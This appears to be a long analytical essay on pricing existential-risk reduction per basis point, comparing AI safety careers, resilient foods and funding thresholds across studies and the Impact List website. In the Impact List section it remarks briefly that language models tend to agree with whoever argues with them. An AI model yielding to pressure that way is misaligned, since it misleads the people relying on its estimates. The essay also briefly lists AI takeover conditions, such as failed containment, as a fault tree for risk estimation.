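Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by comparing projects with one another instead of estimating each one's effect on risk. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* argues that asking how much better one item is than another is more concrete than asking for the value of either.

Nuño Sempere, then at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, tried this twice. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers compared 15 works, from an online comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other.

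The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the works but not on the size of the gaps. One thought the best was about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion. A commenter defended such large ratios by arguing that a short wiki entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers than an influential book, address an issue 1,000 times less important, and contain a thousandth as many new ideas. That argument is reasonable, but if all three estimates were off by a factor of 10 in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 1,000.

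Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when comparing the two directly. Gavin Leech tried hard to be consistent, yet his answers gave one pair a ratio of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another. The app prevented circular rankings, so their absence is not evidence of careful judgment. One researcher also rated his own post much more highly than others did. The researchers each spent only an hour or two on the task and might have done better with more time.

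For the second experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) recruited six researchers to value nine grants to groups working on policy and technical research. Five of the researchers used two methods. One was the app, which now accepted ranges. For the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

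The same person often gave incompatible answers under the two methods. For five of the grants, 9 of the 25 pairs of 90% ranges did not overlap. This is like saying that a grant is worth 10 to 100 units, and later that it is worth 500 to 1,000.

After an hour of discussion, the researchers' final ranges for each grant mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as a weak sign of accuracy and notes that social pressure could also explain it. Wide ranges also overlap easily. For a grant to Oxford University for research on AI governance, one researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's ran from −16 to 54, where a negative value means the grant did harm.

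Comparisons like these can still be converted to basis points if someone estimates how much one of the items reduces existential risk. One participant guessed that a year of Christiano's work cut existential risk by 0.03%, or 3 basis points. A grant judged a third as valuable as a year of his work would then reduce the risk by 1 basis point.

Sempere also estimated the Oxford group's effect directly in basis points. Sempere assumed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that someone in Britain builds it, a 90% chance that the builder is DeepMind, and an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well. The result was 8.1 basis points, or 52 when Sempere replaced the single numbers with ranges.

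Neither figure follows from its inputs. Multiplying the single numbers (0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05) gives 16.2 basis points. Sempere apparently also multiplied by the initial 50%, which the 5-point improvement already takes into account. The ranges give an average of about 5 basis points, so the 52 looks like a misplaced decimal point. Sempere had remarked that a tenfold difference between such estimates was no surprise, and mistakes are easy to miss when people expect that much noise. But anyone can find these mistakes because the steps are public, which isn't possible when a researcher just feels that one grant is 3.3 times as good as another.

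Sempere came to think that quick comparisons suit minor decisions, but that important decisions justify the extra work of explicitly estimating how a project would reduce risk.

### Which errors cancel

A clear advantage of relative judgments is that the evaluator doesn't need to know how likely a catastrophe is. A mistake about that likelihood affects every project's score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. Errors specific to one project still can, just as a wrong health weight for a single illness can change a ranking of treatments.

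The table gives the chance that specific errors alone would put two projects in the wrong order, if those errors are independent, are equally likely to be too high or too low, and fall within the stated factor 90% of the time.

| True ratio between the projects | Errors within a factor of 3 | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 | 7% | 24% | 36% |
| 10 | 1% | 12% | 28% |
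| 100 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 12% |

If estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of 100, an evaluator choosing between two projects, one four times better than the other, would do only somewhat better than chance, but would usually recognize a project that was 100 times better. The unit is therefore more useful for separating excellent projects from nearly worthless ones than for choosing between two good ones.

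Some errors seem to be shared across risks. Tournament participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear war and disease, perhaps because some people are more pessimistic in general. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 between different dangers, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the chance that it causes extinction differed by a factor of eight.

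But the order of the other dangers can change. The next table compares the superforecasters' medians with Toby Ord's 2020 estimates for three hypothetical projects that each remove 1% of one danger.

| Danger reduced by a hundredth | Superforecasters (2022) | Ord (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 38 microdooms | 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 7.4 | 10 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 | 333 |

The superforecasters would rank the nuclear project well above the pathogen project, while Ord would rate the pathogen project 33 times as highly as the nuclear one. Ord's figures cover all existential catastrophes over a century and the superforecasters' figures cover only extinction by 2100, but this difference doesn't obviously explain why the order reverses.

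Averaging several people's estimates would reduce errors that differ from person to person. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's on the questions with known answers. If six evaluators each make independent errors within a factor of 10, averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale lowers the chance of misranking two projects that differ fourfold from 24% to about 4%. The evaluators would have to write down their estimates before discussing them, because discussion can spread one person's mistake to the rest.

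Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters make about the same project. Virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters all overestimated how much mid-2025 AI models would help novices in the lab. If a funder had averaged their forecasts, a project to stop novices from using those models would probably still have ranked too high.

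## Models of how much risk reduction a dollar buys

A model breaks a project's effect on existential risk into quantities that are easier to guess, such as how many people work in a field and how much each person costs.

Some models value a reduction in risk without specifying how to achieve it. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, estimates the benefits of halving all catastrophic risks from human activity over the next century. A funder who accepts that estimate still needs to know how much a dollar reduces risk.

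### One more career in AI safety

In a 2023 post, Nikola used three simple models to estimate how many microdooms one more AI safety career averts. The models start from a field of 350 people and assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

In the first model, returns diminish as the field grows. A field of n people reduces risk by

R(n) = 0.2 × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

so the reduction reaches 20 percentage points at an "ideal" size of 100,000 people. One more person adds the slope of this curve, 0.2 / (n × ln 100,000). With n = 350, that is just under 50 microdooms, which the post gives as 49.

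The second model is linear. It assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 cuts risk by 10 percentage points and that each newcomer contributes equally, which means one career averts about 10 microdooms.

The third model assumes that the existing 350 people have already cut risk by 10 percentage points, and that 10% of them account for 90% of the effect. The post gives a median of 31 microdooms per person, a 90th percentile of 269 and a mean of 286. The mean is 0.1/350, however unequal the contributions are. The median and 90th percentile look too high, since the Pareto distribution the post names would have a median of about 25 and a 90th percentile of about 118.

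The models disagree less about AI safety than their answers of 10, 49 and 286 suggest, because the first and third describe almost the same field. On the first model's curve, 350 people reduce risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each. The next person adds only 50 because the earliest people account for so much of the reduction. Most of the gap between 49 and 286 therefore arises because the first model reports a marginal effect and the third reports an average.

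The gap between 10 and 49 microdooms comes more from the shape of the curve. If the 10-point gain from growing to 10,000 people followed a logarithmic curve instead of a straight line, the next career would avert 85 microdooms, even though the full expansion would produce the same total gain.

It is hard to know which curve is right. The logarithmic one implies that the second person ever to work on AI safety cut existential risk by 120 basis points, which is not credible. Returns might even increase for a while, if one brilliant researcher can't solve the problem alone but an organization can. One reader of the post asked whether a career should count for less if the ideal workforce were 10 million instead of 100,000. In the logarithmic model, that change only lowers the career's effect from 50 microdooms to 35.

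Converting careers into dollars requires the cost of a career, which *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) assumes is $6 million on average. The field has grown since 2023, though its workforce has probably grown less than Coefficient Giving's spending, which rose sixfold. The table shows results for a workforce of 1,000 and for one of 2,100, six times the original figure. The last row assumes that the field's total effect stays at 10 points.

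| Model | Microdooms per career, 350 people | 1,000 people | 2,100 people | Cost per basis point, 350 people | Cost per basis point, 2,100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, next person | 50 | 17 | 8 | $12 million | $73 million |
| Straight line, next person | 10 | 10 | 10 | $58 million | $58 million |
| Average person | 286 | 100 | 48 | $2 million | $13 million |

Growth makes a basis point six times as expensive in the logarithmic model but doesn't change its cost in the straight-line model. A funder who still used the 2023 figure of 49 microdooms could therefore overestimate the value of new AI safety careers several times over, even if they were right about AI.

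### Working backward from the whole field

Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) takes a similar approach to the third model. SoGive commissioned the work, and Sempere published it in July 2026, some years after writing it. Sempere finds the effect of a single researcher too small to picture, so the model starts with the AI safety community as a whole:

- The community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
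- It has 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in the field for 3 to 7 years on average.

The median result is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $93.8 billion, about 3,500 times higher.

As in Lewis's estimate, runs with tiny benefits push up the mean price per basis point. Suppose $1 million is equally likely to buy 1 basis point or 0.0001 basis points. The price per basis point is $1 million in the first case and $10 billion in the second, so the average price is about $5 billion. Yet $1 million buys about half a basis point on average, or about $2 million per basis point.

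Sempere's model is an extreme case of this. Sempere often uses a beta distribution for probabilities, and the published median fits that choice. A beta distribution stretched from 0.01% to 2% puts so much weight near zero that the true average price is infinite. The simulation returned a finite average of $93.8 billion only because it drew a finite number of samples, and a few extreme draws probably supplied nearly all of it. A funder who maximizes expected value should ignore that figure and use the average reduction per dollar, which Sempere reports as 0.1358 basis points per $1 million, or about $7.4 million per basis point.

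The important judgment is how much risk the community has removed. With middling values for the other inputs, the field has cost about $800 million, so a price of $26.7 million per basis point implies that it has removed about 30 basis points of risk. Nikola's third model credits 350 people with removing 1,000 basis points. Sempere chose 2% as the upper limit because 5% or more seemed clearly too high, but SoGive's editors suspected that the true figure could be above that range.

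The result is also an average over all past work. If returns are logarithmic and the field has about 1,700 people, the next dollar achieves only about a seventh as much as the average dollar, and the median price rises to around $200 million. Sempere's partial answer is that MATS, a program that pairs promising researchers with mentors, probably does at least as well as the community's average because it selects its participants carefully.

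Sempere also quotes a default setting from Rethink Priorities' (2023) comparison tool, in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. The post converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price should be between $133 million and $333 million per basis point, about 83 times as high. Neither price is reliable enough to use without checking the tool's original settings. Sempere describes the default as an illustration, and users can enter their own numbers.

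### Following one project step by step

The alternative is to start with a single project and trace how it could prevent a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, provide a structure for AI. They use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident. Their catastrophe requires six conditions:

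1. AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence is possible.
2. Someone builds the first version.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain. If the tree's six conditions had probabilities of 80%, 90%, 50%, 40%, 90% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe would be their product, 11.7%. A law that lowered the second probability from 90% to 89% would cut the risk by 13 basis points, and research that lowered the fourth from 40% to 39% would cut it by 29 basis points. Both effects are then in the same unit, and someone who disagrees with the comparison can say which of the six probabilities they think is wrong.

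The tree covers only scenarios in which an AI seizes control, though, so preventing other risks does not add to an intervention's score. A law that stopped people from using AI to build weapons, for example, would score zero.

In Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, written in 2022, Marie Buhl estimated the costs and benefits of a different kind of project, a series of pilots for "resilient foods" such as seaweed, protein from leaves and crops in quickly built greenhouses. These foods could feed people if a large nuclear war filled the upper atmosphere with smoke, which could block sunlight and cause a worldwide famine. The pilots would cost $10 million to $100 million. Buhl gave them a 15–60% chance of leaving governments or philanthropists with strong food plans, and guessed that such plans would remove 5–30% of the existential risk from a nuclear winter.

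The estimate was about $260 million per basis point, with a rough 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Taking the geometric middle of each input range gives about $150 million, so the published figure is at least consistent with its inputs. Buhl spent about 10 hours on the first version and another 5 to 10 revising it, and called two of the main inputs "just my intuition". The estimate also made the pilots look about ten times less cost-effective than affordable high-grade protective equipment for pandemics, which Buhl had evaluated with a similarly rough method.

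### Resilient foods against AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues had already made the most sustained attempt to measure projects from two fields on one scale, comparing resilient foods with AI safety. Several of them worked with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches these foods. The team built two versions of the food model. The first used a survey of global catastrophe researchers and inputs chosen by David Denkenberger. The second used inputs from his co-author Anders Sandberg.

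For nuclear war, the calculation multiplies the yearly chance of war, the number of years the preparations stay useful, the share of humanity's future value a war would destroy, and the share of that loss the foods would prevent. The table compares the average inputs for the two versions with Buhl's. The last two rows are rough products of the inputs, so they differ from the published results.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version | Buhl |
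|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war | 0.6% a year | 0.5% a year | 5–26% this century |
| Years of usefulness | 20 | 75 | Rest of the century |
| Loss if war happens | 42% | 7% | 0.12–2% |
| Share of loss prevented | 30% | 20% | 5–30%, if the pilots succeed |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million | $10–100 million |
| Basis points averted | 150 | 53 | 0.2 |
| Cost per basis point | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | $150 million |

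The two versions reach similar prices from different assumptions. The survey's respondents gave an estimate of the lasting damage from a war that was six times Sandberg's, but Sandberg expected the preparations to cost half as much and stay useful nearly four times as long. Their agreement on the final price is therefore weaker support for it than it appears.

For AI, Denkenberger and colleagues start with an existential risk of about 5%. They assume that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each researcher who joins now eventually leads to an average of 2.3 researchers in the field. Multiplying these averages gives about 10 microdooms per career, the same as in Nikola's straight-line model. At $6 million per career, that is about $58 million per basis point. The median from the full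 simulation is higher, about $250 million.

The next table gives the main results. Each ratio is the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods divided by that of AI safety, and each percentage is the modeled probability that resilient foods are more cost-effective.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) |
| Average over the whole program | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
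| The next dollar now | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |

Much of the ratio of 400 comes from assuming logarithmic returns, meaning that the next dollar's value is inversely proportional to the money already spent. Under $1 million had gone to resilient foods, so the next dollar counted for about 20 times as much as the average one. For AI safety, the comparison used the value of the three billionth dollar. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that resilient foods deserve more money overall. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, found a similar advantage at the margin but still concluded that AI safety should receive more money in total.

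Three reviewers evaluated *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal, which publishes its reviews openly. One of them thought logarithmic returns were the wrong model. If inventing a workable food system takes about $86 million, spending achieves nothing until the work is complete. The authors replied that early research and planning are cheap and raise the chance of success. That is plausible, but it supports only some diminishing returns, not the particular curve behind the 400.

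The same reviewer found it absurd that $86 million could remove about 40% of the harm of a full-scale nuclear war, and the authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low. They also converted their median, 2 × 10^−10 of the future's potential per dollar, into 500 basis points per $1 billion, when the correct figure is 2,000. Only 8 of 32 researchers answered the survey, including four ALLFED affiliates and two of the paper's authors. The paper acknowledges that this could bias the results toward resilient foods.

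Buhl found ALLFED's estimates about 100 times as optimistic as the *Speedrun*'s, mainly because ALLFED's figures for the damage from nuclear war are higher. The survey version's range for that damage is 1% to 90%, and Buhl's is 0.12% to 2%. The geometric midpoints of these ranges differ by a factor of about 20. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement over how much a food project would help, which Buhl estimated at a factor of 2 to 5.

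Part of the factor-of-20 difference may arise because the two estimates measure different things. Denkenberger and colleagues count any loss of the future's value, including the loss if a war leaves survivors with worse values and advanced AI then makes those values permanent. Buhl counts existential catastrophes and thought mostly about famine. Denkenberger and colleagues' unit is therefore close to a value-weighted basis point, while Buhl's is an ordinary one, so the two prices are not strictly in the same unit.

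### The argument in 2026

The comparison came up again in July and August 2026, in the comments on *Introducing Impact List*, a post about a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. An ALLFED researcher who had worked on the papers argued that the site should treat donations to ALLFED much like donations to AI safety. The site put the cost of AI safety at $1.2 million per microdoom, while the papers' median was $2.5 million, which the researcher called pretty good agreement.

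They agreed much less about food. Buhl's estimate is $2.6 million per microdoom, about the same as the papers' median for AI safety. The site's creator had AI models analyze ALLFED, and the analysis assumed that a marginal dollar donated to such an organization does only a third as much good as a dollar spent on Buhl's pilots, which would raise the cost to $7.8 million per microdoom. The researcher objected that ALLFED has received so little money that its next dollar should do more good than Buhl estimated, and that it now plans cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions.

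The researcher also thought that the papers' conclusion still held despite changes since about 2021. Far more than $3 billion will probably go to AI safety, which lowers the value of the next dollar there. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics have become more likely each year. But advanced AI now seems closer, and if it ends those dangers, food preparations will be useful for fewer years.

These changes can cancel out. The survey version's ratio for the 100 millionth dollar is 6. If AI safety spending reaches $12 billion instead of $3 billion, logarithmic returns raise the ratio to 24. If food preparations also stay useful for 5 years instead of 20, it falls back to 6. If the existential risk from AI is 20% instead of 5%, the ratio would fall further, to 1.5, and using Buhl's figures for nuclear war would then put AI safety well ahead.

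The common unit narrowed the argument over whether to fund food or AI safety, but didn't settle it. People who started with a general disagreement about the two fields could see that they roughly agreed on the cost of AI safety and disagreed on the lasting damage from nuclear war. More research on how societies recover from famine could change the estimates of that damage, while a better estimate of what an AI safety researcher costs would hardly help resolve the disagreement.

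### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate were unbiased, the project at the top of the list would probably avert less risk than estimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose three projects would each avert 10 microdooms, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 5 or 15, so it is right on average. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate has a 7 in 8 chance of picking one estimated at 15. The chosen project's estimate therefore averages 13.75 microdooms, although the project would avert only 10.

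The highest estimate tends to be further above the truth when a funder compares more projects or when the errors are larger. If a funder compares ten equally good projects, and 90% of the estimates are within a factor of 10 of the truth, the highest estimate is typically about eight times too high.

The usual remedy is to move each estimate toward the value of a typical project, moving less reliable estimates further. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for this kind of adjustment in 2011. The table applies it to two projects, with the value of a typical project set at 1, and assumes that true values and errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

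| Project | Estimate | 90% of errors are within | Corrected, if 90% of projects are within a factor of 3 of typical | Corrected, if within a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 20 | A factor of 10 | 1.7 | 11 |
| Well studied | 5 | A factor of 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

If projects don't differ much, the speculative project's high estimate is mostly luck and the well-studied one is the better choice, but if they differ enormously, the speculative project still ranks first. So the correction also requires a judgment about how much safety projects vary, and the researchers in Sempere's first experiment disagreed about such ratios by many orders of magnitude.

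Correcting only the final list may not be enough. People tend to join a field because they estimate its value to be high, and then they supply the inputs for its models. This selection effect could bias inputs from AI safety researchers as much as those from ALLFED.

### Projects that might raise risk

Some projects could make a catastrophe more likely. Sempere notes that people from the rationality community, an online movement long concerned about AI, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success drew in competitors who care less about safety. Safety research could also give governments false confidence, or fix small failures that would otherwise have been warnings.

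Sempere's model counts only the positive effects, on the grounds that technical safety research is relatively harmless. Including negative effects could greatly reduce the estimate. If the field's research has removed 30 basis points of risk, but there is a 25% chance that the attention it drew to AI added 100, the expected benefit is only 5 basis points. Sempere suggests that donors could stick to work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, or accept some chance of a bad grant. Another possibility is that AI already gets so much attention that safety work can't add much more. That seems right for a new grant, but it doesn't justify leaving any harm from past publicity out of an average over the field's history.

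Denkenberger and colleagues left out the possibility that work on resilient foods or AI safety does net harm, because either could and they saw no reason to expect more harm from one than the other. The Unjournal reviewer pointed out that resilient foods could then rank above AI safety even if both were harmful, and wanted each compared with doing nothing. A common unit makes that comparison easy because doing nothing scores zero.

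The food model includes a small deduction for moral hazard, the worry that leaders with a food plan will fear nuclear war less. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate it from the Cold War, when warnings of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals fell by about 20%, which they think reduced the potential damage by perhaps 10%. From this weak response they calculate that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit. The survey version uses a more cautious 4%.

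How much moral hazard matters depends on how well the foods work. If they would prevent 30% of the damage from a war, the chance of war would have to rise by 43% of its current level to cancel the benefit. With Buhl's more modest inputs, the pilots prevent about 4% of the existential risk from nuclear war, so a rise of about 4% would cancel the benefit.

A price per basis point is also misleading when a project might raise risk. Suppose a $100 million project is equally likely to lower risk by 3 basis points or raise it by 1. It averts 1 basis point on average, so the price is $100 million per basis point. But averaging the two possible prices, $33 million and −$100 million, gives −$33 million, which is meaningless. Buhl's model sometimes produced negative prices, and Buhl excluded those runs before taking the median. Evaluators can avoid the problem by averaging basis points per dollar,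 with harm counted as negative.

A reader of the *Speedrun* did allow for harm, and estimated that relieving food shortages worldwide after a sudden loss of sunlight would improve the future by 38 basis points, with a range from −74 to 201. In the reader's model, relief limited to a single country made the future worse on average for 59 of 145 countries, because it would give more influence to countries that scored poorly on social and economic measures. It is contestable whether those measures show that a country's influence is good or bad. The 38 basis points (0.38%) are more than twice the total existential risk of 0.18% that Buhl assigned to nuclear war this century, so the reader and Buhl were probably not measuring the same thing either.

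## How funders and evaluators have used the unit

A funder still has to decide whether $260 million per basis point is a good price for a project. Since 2021, several people have proposed funding thresholds, meaning the highest price a funder should pay, ranging from about $5 million to $20 billion per basis point.

### Where the thresholds came from

One of the earliest figures came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In a January 2021 podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she explained how the foundation thought about its "last dollar". If returns diminish, the last dollar it gives away will do the least good. A dollar spent today leaves one less to spend at the end, so the foundation should fund anything that does more good than the last dollar would.

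Open Philanthropy had a minimum estimate of that value for global health because GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, could absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money. Cotra looked for a similar fallback for existential risk. She chose research that would cut the time needed to develop a vaccine or antiviral drug for a new virus from several months or a year to a few weeks. The world would probably develop these tools eventually, so the research gets credit only for the risk it removes before then.

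On Toby Ord's 2020 estimate, engineered pathogens carry an existential risk of about 3.3 basis points a year. If the program delivered the tools one year early and they removed a tenth of that risk, it would avert 0.33 basis points. Cotra estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. At that rate, averting 0.33 basis points would cost about $6.7 billion. She called the estimate conservative and thought work on AI was more cost-effective.

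In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked the Effective Altruism Forum how much to pay for each basis point of existential risk reduction. Zhang favored funding projects robustly estimated to cost $100 million per basis point, and leaned towards funding a project at $300 million if it couldn't wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against full funding but thought research and seed money were worthwhile. Zhang opposed funding at well over $10 billion.

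Zhang got the lowest price by taking a project that people had recently changed their minds about funding and working out what price the change implied. Zhang then adjusted for probable bias in favor of the project and for money that might arrive later. A threshold found this way mostly reflects funders' current practice, so it is weak evidence about what they should do.

The threshold can still rule out whole fields. Ord put the existential risk from asteroids at about 1 microdoom per century. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating that risk would be worth only $1 million.

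Rethink Priorities used two thresholds in 2022 when deciding which new organizations to help start, a usual bar of $500 million per basis point of risk reduction and a stricter one of $100 million. Marie Buhl estimated that resilient food pilots would cost $260 million per basis point, which met only the usual bar. Buhl still advised against starting a project, partly because protective equipment for pandemics looked like better value and partly because other groups knew more about food. By the time of publication, Buhl thought the bar was probably outdated because the funding situation had changed.

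SoGive began with its standard of £5,000 per life saved. This implies £4 billion per basis point of existential risk reduction if we count only people alive today, and up to £2.5 × 10^55, more than all the money in the world, if we count everyone who might ever live. SoGive then collected answers from eight people and proposed their median, about $1 billion (£750 million), as a tentative standard.

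| Date | Who | Price per basis point | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Cotra | $20 billion | What could a very large pandemic program achieve if nothing better needed the money? |
| November 2021 | Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | What should funders pay, given their money and the projects on offer? |
| Autumn 2022 | Rethink Priorities | $500 million, or $100 million for the stricter bar | Is this project idea worth developing? |
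| Late 2022 or 2023 | SoGive | £750 million | What is the middle of other people's answers? |
| Published July 2026, written earlier | Sempere | $5.4 million and about $3 billion | Below what price is a project clearly good, and above what price is it clearly bad? |

### Three meanings of a price

People who gave very different figures may have been answering different questions. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere separates three: how much a basis point of risk reduction is worth, at what price it would match the best global health charities, and how cheaply a funder can buy it.

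The value of a basis point is very high even without counting future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, so avoiding one basis point is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for 340 million Americans. Jones also estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a roughly 0.3% mortality risk. With GDP at about $21 trillion, that was around $28 billion per basis point.

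To match global health charities, an intervention must reduce risk at a much lower price. An 80,000 Hours newsletter, which its author quoted in a reply to *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, put that price at $234 billion per percentage point, or $2.34 billion per basis point. That is about $3,000 per expected life saved among people alive today. Cotra's pandemic program, at $20 billion per basis point, would cost about $25,000 per life on the same measure. Clara, who cares only about people alive today, would therefore rank it below malaria nets, but Asha would rank it far above them.

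The cheapest basis point available may cost even less. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to Sempere in better mental health and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake. Similarly, a project that costs $1 billion per basis point beats the global health price of $2.34 billion, but if other projects cost $100 million per basis point, a funder with $1 billion could avert ten basis points instead of one. Sempere suspects that people have overvalued projects by confusing what a basis point is worth with what it costs.

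Sempere's own lower threshold assumes that funders would willingly spend all their money to eliminate existential risk. Dividing $3 billion to $15 billion by a risk of 7% to 30% gives an average of about $5.4 million per basis point. This threshold rises with the money available. Coefficient Giving now expects dozens of philanthropists to try to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. With $50 billion and a risk of 18.5%, the middle of Sempere's range, the threshold would be about $27 million per basis point.

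The upper threshold comes from a hypothetical public project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and cuts risk from 100% to zero, at a median cost of about $3 billion per basis point. Sempere admits that this doesn't strictly limit what a small donor should pay, but argues that a more expensive method could not solve the problem even if all of humanity adopted it. That is a good reason to reject a method as a complete solution, but a weaker reason to reject a small project that removes the last part of a risk after cheaper projects have removed the rest.

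### How numbers spread

In September 2022, Zhang added a warning to the original answer that the figures were off the cuff. Zhang worried that people would base large decisions and further research on them, creating an "information cascade", in which people copy one another's conclusions and mistake the copies for independent support.

In an unpublished document, Thomas Kwa, another forum contributor, worked backward from Zhang's estimate to price many other projects. SoGive included Zhang's answer in its median, along with answers from people who had read Zhang's. One of those people, William Kiely, said he had chosen his figure before looking for reasons to support it.

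SoGive's median also mixes the three questions. Sempere's answer in Zhang's thread, $16 trillion per basis point, was based on the value of saving lives, and Cotra's answer described a fallback. Without those two, the median falls from about $1 billion to between $227 million and $577 million, depending on which end of Zhang's middling range one uses.

Another collection of thresholds had a median of about $460 million per basis point. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* combines that median with 1.4 × 10^52 future lives to get about 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. The post uses this calculation to show how people conclude that reducing the risk is astronomically cost-effective, a conclusion it rejects. A threshold is the performance a funder demands, which a project may not deliver, so using it to estimate what projects achieve assumes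 that funders judged them correctly.

### Impact List

Impact List, the website behind the 2026 argument about resilient foods, comes close to the original hope for a common unit. It covers 73 wealthy philanthropists and divides their donations into 28 cause areas. Users can edit the "cost per microprobability" for work on existential risk. Population growth, the discount rate and the time horizon are separate, site-wide settings, so Asha and Clara can enter different views about the future without changing their estimates of how much a donation changes the risk.

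The site's figure for AI safety is $1.2 million per microprobability, or $120 million per basis point. The next table shows how much the other settings matter. Its figures are based on a constant population of 8.3 billion, one QALY for each year of life lost, and the site's conversion of 80 QALYs to one life.

| Time horizon and discount rate | Cost per life saved through AI safety |
|---|---|
| 40 years, no discounting | $290 |
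| 10,000 years, no discounting | $1.16 |
| No limit, 3% discounting | $350 |

The price per microprobability is the same in every row. Users can also publish their settings as a link, so a reader who disagrees with a ranking can check whether the disagreement is about the future or about what the money buys.

Most of the site's estimates come from language models, which gather existing research and propose values for each assumption. The creator reviews some of the results and publishes the reasoning behind them, but considers trust the project's biggest obstacle. Users can't see the prompts, and the process depends on the judgment of one person who has no reputation as a researcher. Letting the models revise estimates automatically in response to comments could weaken trust further, because they tend to agree with whoever argues with them.

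The dispute about ALLFED, the resilient food charity, shows another weakness. The models lowered its estimated benefits for this century because earlier studies had covered its policy work but not its pilots, and lowered its estimated long-term benefits because a study had covered pilots but not policy work. An ALLFED researcher objected that it made more sense to assume in both cases that the unstudied work was about as cost-effective as the studied work. The objection seems right unless there is some reason to think the unstudied work is worse, because otherwise a charity's estimate falls for every activity that nobody has had time to evaluate.

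Zhang's warning applies here too. The models rely heavily on research from the effective altruism community, so the similarity between $120 million and Zhang's $100 million is only weak evidence that either figure is correct.

Other readers doubted that people would accept any ranking built on assumptions they don't share, or objected that a billionaire could rank highly while doing great harm outside philanthropy. The creator has considered a version limited to existential risk from AI. It would avoid many of the hardest comparisons between causes and need less agreement about values, but it would no longer allow comparison with malaria nets.

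### What large funders do now

Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do not appear to publish the results of their grants in basis points. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists more than 250 grants from one of its funds, worth over $400 million, but gives no estimate of how much risk they removed.

Coefficient Giving does have some kind of threshold. In the discussion of its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), a staff member wrote that some good organizations could use more money but "not above our ROI [return on investment] bar on the current margin". The staff member didn't say what unit the return is measured in, so outsiders can't compare this bar with Zhang's or Sempere's.

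The remark was a reply to a reader who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The reader named five groups that could each make good use of another $10 million, including METR, which tests AI models, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The fund's evaluators spend a month or two looking into such groups, then recommend millions of dollars in grants based largely on common sense. The reader couldn't understand how that process could work well while Coefficient Giving had too few people to give its money away.

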